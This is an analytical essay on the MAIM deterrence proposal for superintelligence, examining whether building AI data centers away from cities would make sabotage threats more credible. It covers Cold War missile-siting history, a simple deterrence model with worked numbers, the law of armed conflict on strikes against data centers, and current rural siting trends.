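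The time gained might also be hard to use well. An attacker that wanted a treaty would have to negotiate with a country it had just bombed. An attacker that feared an AI beyond human control would have given its rival a reason to move the project into protected military sites and worry less about safety. The model's author thinks these effects could defeat the purpose of the delay. That seems likely after an attack on dozens of sites, but talks might be easier after a single act of sabotage that stopped one training run for a few months.

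## The proposal to build AI data centers away from cities

An attack on an AI campus could kill people who live nearby. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend building large AI data centers in remote areas, as one of several measures to keep MAIM stable. However, an enemy has less reason to spare a campus if attacking it would kill few people.

### City avoidance

Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea city avoidance and take it from the Cold War. They write that the superpowers deliberately put missile silos and command posts far from large populations, and that building AI data centers in remote places would likewise keep cities out of the crossfire. Their other measures also aim to stop sabotage from growing into a wider war. Rival governments would make clear in advance how they might escalate, improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles, and allow inspections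 so that nobody bombs a data center that only runs consumer services. They would also agree to leave their largest data centers open to attack by not fortifying them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests building data centers away from critical military and civilian infrastructure so that rivals can sabotage them with less loss of life and less risk of escalation. This advice is only for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. For those who prefer the race, Delaney suggests hardening data centers and investing in AI training spread across many sites.

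### Silos, bombers and cities

The history of American missile silos only partly supports the comparison. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* gives distance from population centers as one reason for putting Minuteman nuclear missiles in that region, since a Soviet attack would directly threaten fewer people. Sites far from the coast also had more warning of missiles fired from submarines. Range also affected the choice of sites. A design flaw cut the first Minutemen's range from 6,300 to 4,300 miles, but they could still reach the Soviet Union from Montana, according to a history from Malmstrom Air Force Base in that state. The Air Force had earlier considered sites as far south as Georgia and Texas, the National Park Service reports.

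The Air Force put its larger Titan missiles closer to cities. Phoenix Magazine's *Tucson's Titanic Warheads* reports that it based them at Tucson, Little Rock and Wichita. In June 1960 the Air Force announced 18 silos around Tucson, 20 to 35 miles from the city, according to the Arizona Daily Star. James McDonald, a physicist at the University of Arizona, wanted all the silos east of the city so that the prevailing wind would carry fallout away from it. An Air Force colonel replied that the distance was "immaterial" because the bombers based there had made Tucson a prime target for ten years. McDonald's campaign failed. Most people welcomed the $80 million project as a boost to the local economy, according to Phoenix Magazine.

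Command posts fit the claim even less well. The Pentagon is just outside Washington, the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force was on the edge of Omaha, and the main air defense bunker was beside Colorado Springs.

Missile silos also needed to be farther from cities than data centers do, because an attack on them would probably have been nuclear, and fallout can kill people far downwind. Unless it misses, a conventional missile aimed at a data center mainly endangers people at or near the site. A campus several kilometers outside a town could therefore be almost as safe for the townspeople as one in a desert.

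The closest Cold War parallel is a plan to spread bombers among airfields at large cities, which *Dispersal, Deterrence, and Damage* examined in 1961. The plan would have strengthened deterrence without the cost of new bases, because the Soviet Union would have had more targets to destroy in a first strike. But it would also have created urgent targets at cities that the Soviet Union might otherwise have left alone. The paper weighs the better chance of preventing war against the greater damage if war came anyway. Building data centers away from cities poses the reverse problem, since each attack would do less damage but attacks might become more likely.

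A similar worry arose in 1962, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should target Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), the economist Thomas Schelling saw an advantage in keeping cities intact as hostages, because a government that still has something to lose has a reason to stop fighting. But many Americans feared that the prospect of a limited war would make governments more willing to use nuclear weapons, according to an introduction to *McNamara’s “No Cities” Speech*, and McNamara soon played the idea down. Krepon's *No Cities* adds the practical difficulty that many military targets were in or near cities. Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid that difficulty by separating data centers from cities before any conflict starts.

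### When is a threat believable?

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, writes that the hard part of threatening war is to keep the threat from sounding like a bluff. It will sound like one if carrying it out would leave the attacker worse off than doing nothing. Let *G* be what the attacker expects to gain from a strike, *R* the expected cost of retaliation, and *K* the cost to the attacker of killing civilians, including outrage abroad and its own reluctance. The attacker carries out the threat only if

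*G* > *R* + *K*

Suppose that stopping a rival's AI project is worth 100 to the attacker, in arbitrary units, and that it expects to lose 70 from retaliation. If the campus is in a city, the attacker loses another 50 from killing civilians (*K*). Its losses total 120, so it would not carry out its threat to strike. If the campus is in a remote area, *K* might be only 5, which lowers the total to 75, and the attacker would strike. A government that understands this has a reason to stop the project and so avoid the strike.

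Moving data centers from the city to the remote area also makes more projects worth attacking. An attacker would strike a project in the city only if it valued stopping the project at more than 120, but in the remote area any value above 75 is enough. The move therefore exposes projects between 75 and 120 to attack, including any that the attacker has mistaken for a bid for superintelligence.

Strikes could still become rarer if the stronger threat deterred enough projects. Suppose that when data centers are in cities, a government has a 90% chance of starting a dangerous project and its rival would attack such a project 20% of the time, so the chance of a strike is 18%. If moving data centers away from cities raises the chance of an attack on such a project to 80%, strikes become less likely only if the chance of a dangerous project falls below 22.5%. If it falls only to 50%, the chance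 of a strike rises to 40%.

The number of deaths also depends on escalation. Suppose a strike kills 1,000 people at a city site and 20 at a remote one, and either strike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills a million.

| | City site | Remote site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a strike | 18% | 40% |
| Expected deaths from the strike itself | 180 | 8 |
| Expected deaths from a wider war | 9,000 | 20,000 |

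In this example, remote siting saves lives only if it also cuts the chance that a strike leads to war from 5% to below about 2.3%. It might, because a government can more easily settle for a limited response when its citizens are not demanding revenge for hundreds of deaths. But nobody has evidence for any of these probabilities, and the case for remote siting depends much more on them than on how many people live near a campus.

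### Would governments agree to it?

A government might agree to build AI data centers away from cities to protect its own citizens, or in exchange for a rival doing the same. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite. The proposal may still sound naive, because it asks governments to make valuable sites easier to attack, which they usually try to avoid. A government that planned to race its rivals to develop AI would prefer to make its compute harder to destroy.

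*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centers out geographically and treating them as critical infrastructure. Dispersal lowers a different term of the inequality, *G*, because an attacker gains much less from a strike that can destroy only a tenth of a project. That helps the owner but weakens MAIM, which needs each project to remain easy to stop.

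The danger of attacking a nuclear power's homeland is a harder objection to answer. If retaliation would harm the attacker by 500 instead of 70, cutting *K* from 50 to 5 lowers the total only from 550 to 505, which is still far more than the 100 the attacker would gain from the strike. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflicts, and that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it could look more aggressive than the attacker intended.

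Supporters of MAIM can reply that rivals would begin with cyberattacks or covert sabotage, which would show that they were serious and leave time to negotiate. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM, but it makes siting less important, because a cyberattack that stops a training run would kill few people even if the data center were in a city.

Delaney's probabilities suggest that remote siting would have only a modest effect. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. If remote siting made China more willing to act, raising the second probability from 60% to 70%, the combined chance would be about 29%.

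Location also matters less if the attacker cares little about civilians. Russia hit data centers inside Kyiv office buildings and kept attacking after people died. For an attacker like that, *K* is small wherever the data center is. Remote siting would most strengthen the threats of governments that worry about killing civilians, and those governments may be the least likely to attack.

People far from the campus can be harmed too, if they lose electricity or a service they rely on. Suppose that 30 of the 50 units of *K* at the city site came from such harm and 20 from deaths nearby. Moving the campus might cut the 20 to 2, but the 30 would remain. The attacker would then lose 102 in total and gain 100, so the threat would remain a bluff. A remote campus that used its own power plant and only trained models would avoid most of this harm. But many campuses also run models for customers, and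 their owners would have to move that work elsewhere.

### The law on attacking data centers

Under the United Nations Charter, a state may use force without the Security Council's permission only in self-defense against an armed attack, and a government would struggle to show that a rival's training run was one. A peacetime strike under MAIM would therefore probably be illegal wherever the data center stood. Once fighting starts, the law of armed conflict binds both sides, whoever began it, and the data center's location becomes relevant to whether a strike is legal.

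An attacker may lawfully target a data center only if it is a military objective. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, this means that the data center contributes to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and that destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

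The legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply this test to cloud sites in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. They find that the particular building must serve military operations, or be almost certain to do so in the future, and that a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. This test would be hard to meet for an attacker that wanted to destroy a commercial AI project because of what its model might one day do.

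The Intercept cites an Amazon data center in Indiana where Anthropic built its model Claude, which American forces reportedly used to speed up airstrikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that past training would not make the data center a lawful target. He said it could become one if it were currently training the model for military operations, for example to recognize objects better.

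Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders are to presume that a site whose use is unclear is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise. In the 2015 edition, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained such a presumption and argued that the presumption encouraged defenders to mix military and civilian sites, according to *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017). Lawyers disagree about Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt think they were illegal if the sites had no military use, but say that too little information is public for a definitive judgment.

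Legally, an object is either civilian or a military objective. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) points out that "dual-use" is not a legal category. Under the prevailing view, military use of one part of a building makes the whole building a military objective.

Even then, an attack is illegal if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, the United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a building if an attacker cannot hit the military part separately, but the Red Cross does. Under both views, the attacker has to consider harm to people living nearby and any foreseeable deaths farther away, such as those of patients whose hospital loses a critical service. Inconvenience, such as trouble accessing a bank account, does not count.

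Remote siting therefore makes it easier to justify attacking a data center that an army uses. Under the American and Israeli view, it could remove most of the civilian harm that the attacker has to consider. Article 57 also requires an attacker to choose, among military objectives that offer a similar advantage, the one that puts civilians in the least danger. An attacker deciding between a campus in a city and an equally useful one on an empty plain would have to choose the one on the plain. A campus beside a nuclear plant may have extra protection under Article 56.

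### The defender's duties

Article 58 requires governments, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* quotes a Red Cross commentary that recommends starting in peacetime, for example by preventing certain kinds of construction in particular places. It also notes that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated Article 58 as customary law. Avoiding cities is therefore close to a legal duty for a data center built to serve an army. Governments have no such duty for a purely civilian campus, but a government that might take over a campus in wartime has reason to plan ahead.

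The word "feasible" gives governments wide discretion. McKenzie and Massingham note that armies and civilians share many cables and systems, which makes separation difficult. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that armies could at least keep their data out of centers that hold critical civilian records, such as health or banking data. South Korea built a separate data center for its armed forces. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all, and wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets.

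The United States does not clearly follow this principle. The Intercept reports that Oracle runs cloud facilities for the Pentagon in Chicago and Phoenix, two of the country's largest cities. A data center used only by the military is the clearest case of a military objective, so the argument for building away from cities applies more strongly to these facilities than to a commercial AI campus in the countryside.

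A government could also try to protect a military data center by deliberately surrounding it with civilians, which would raise *K* in the inequality. Article 51 forbids using the presence of civilians to shield a military objective. A company that builds in a city to be near its customers is not doing this, because it does not intend to use its neighbors as protection. If a government broke the rule, the attacker would still have to take the civilians into account.

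### Where companies are building

Developers are already choosing sites away from cities for commercial reasons. In a Pew Research Center analysis, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) found that 67% of planned American data centers are in rural areas, compared with 13% of those already operating. They counted a little over 1,500 planned sites and 3,000 existing ones in February. If companies built every planned site, about 31% of American data centers would be rural.

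Data Center Frontier's *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* reports that the availability of electricity now matters more than network delay when companies choose a data center site. Land is also easier to find outside cities.

Local opposition can push developers elsewhere, but rural areas are not necessarily more welcoming. In a Redfin survey reported by MBA Newslink, 53% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their neighborhood and 34% supported one. Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026) describes another survey, of about 1,000 adults, in which rural residents were the most concerned on average. They worried most about electricity prices, then about the loss of farmland and overuse of water. If war became a serious possibility, they might also object to the danger, as McDonald did in Tucson. The Intercept compares the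 spread of data centers to the "nuclear sponge", the idea that missile fields in thinly populated states would draw Soviet warheads away from cities.

Seets and Radde use the Census Bureau's definition of rural, which covers everything outside an urban area, so a rural site can be just beyond a suburb. Their figures also count large and small data centers equally, and two of the five largest AI sites in the United States are in the Memphis and Atlanta areas. Still, they found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data center and that the planned ones would raise this only to 42%. Developers are therefore carrying out much of the proposal without any agreement between governments, though they could move back toward cities if power became easier to get there.

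### Federal land and military bases

The US government has also offered its own land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, for AI data centers and new power plants. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease land on five bases. One was Davis-Monthan, the base whose bombers the colonel had mentioned in 1960. It is in Tucson, so a data center on a military base is not necessarily far from a city.

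Renting land from the government does not by itself make a private data center a military objective, but an enemy could more easily argue that a data center on a military base served the armed forces, particularly if it ran some military software. The base is a military objective, and Klonowska and Schmitt note that lawyers disagree about how an attacker should treat civilian buildings on a base. A developer that wanted to keep its campus clearly civilian would do better to build off base.

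A base offers some protection in return. It has guards, and the armed forces have legal powers against drones that private owners lack. An attack on a base would also look more like the start of a war. In the earlier example, the remote campus was worth attacking because the attacker expected to lose 70 from retaliation and only 5 from civilian deaths. If putting the same campus on a base raised the expected loss from retaliation to 100, the total would be 105, and the threat would be a bluff again. Putting a data center on a base could therefore strengthen the legal case for a strike while making the strike less likely.
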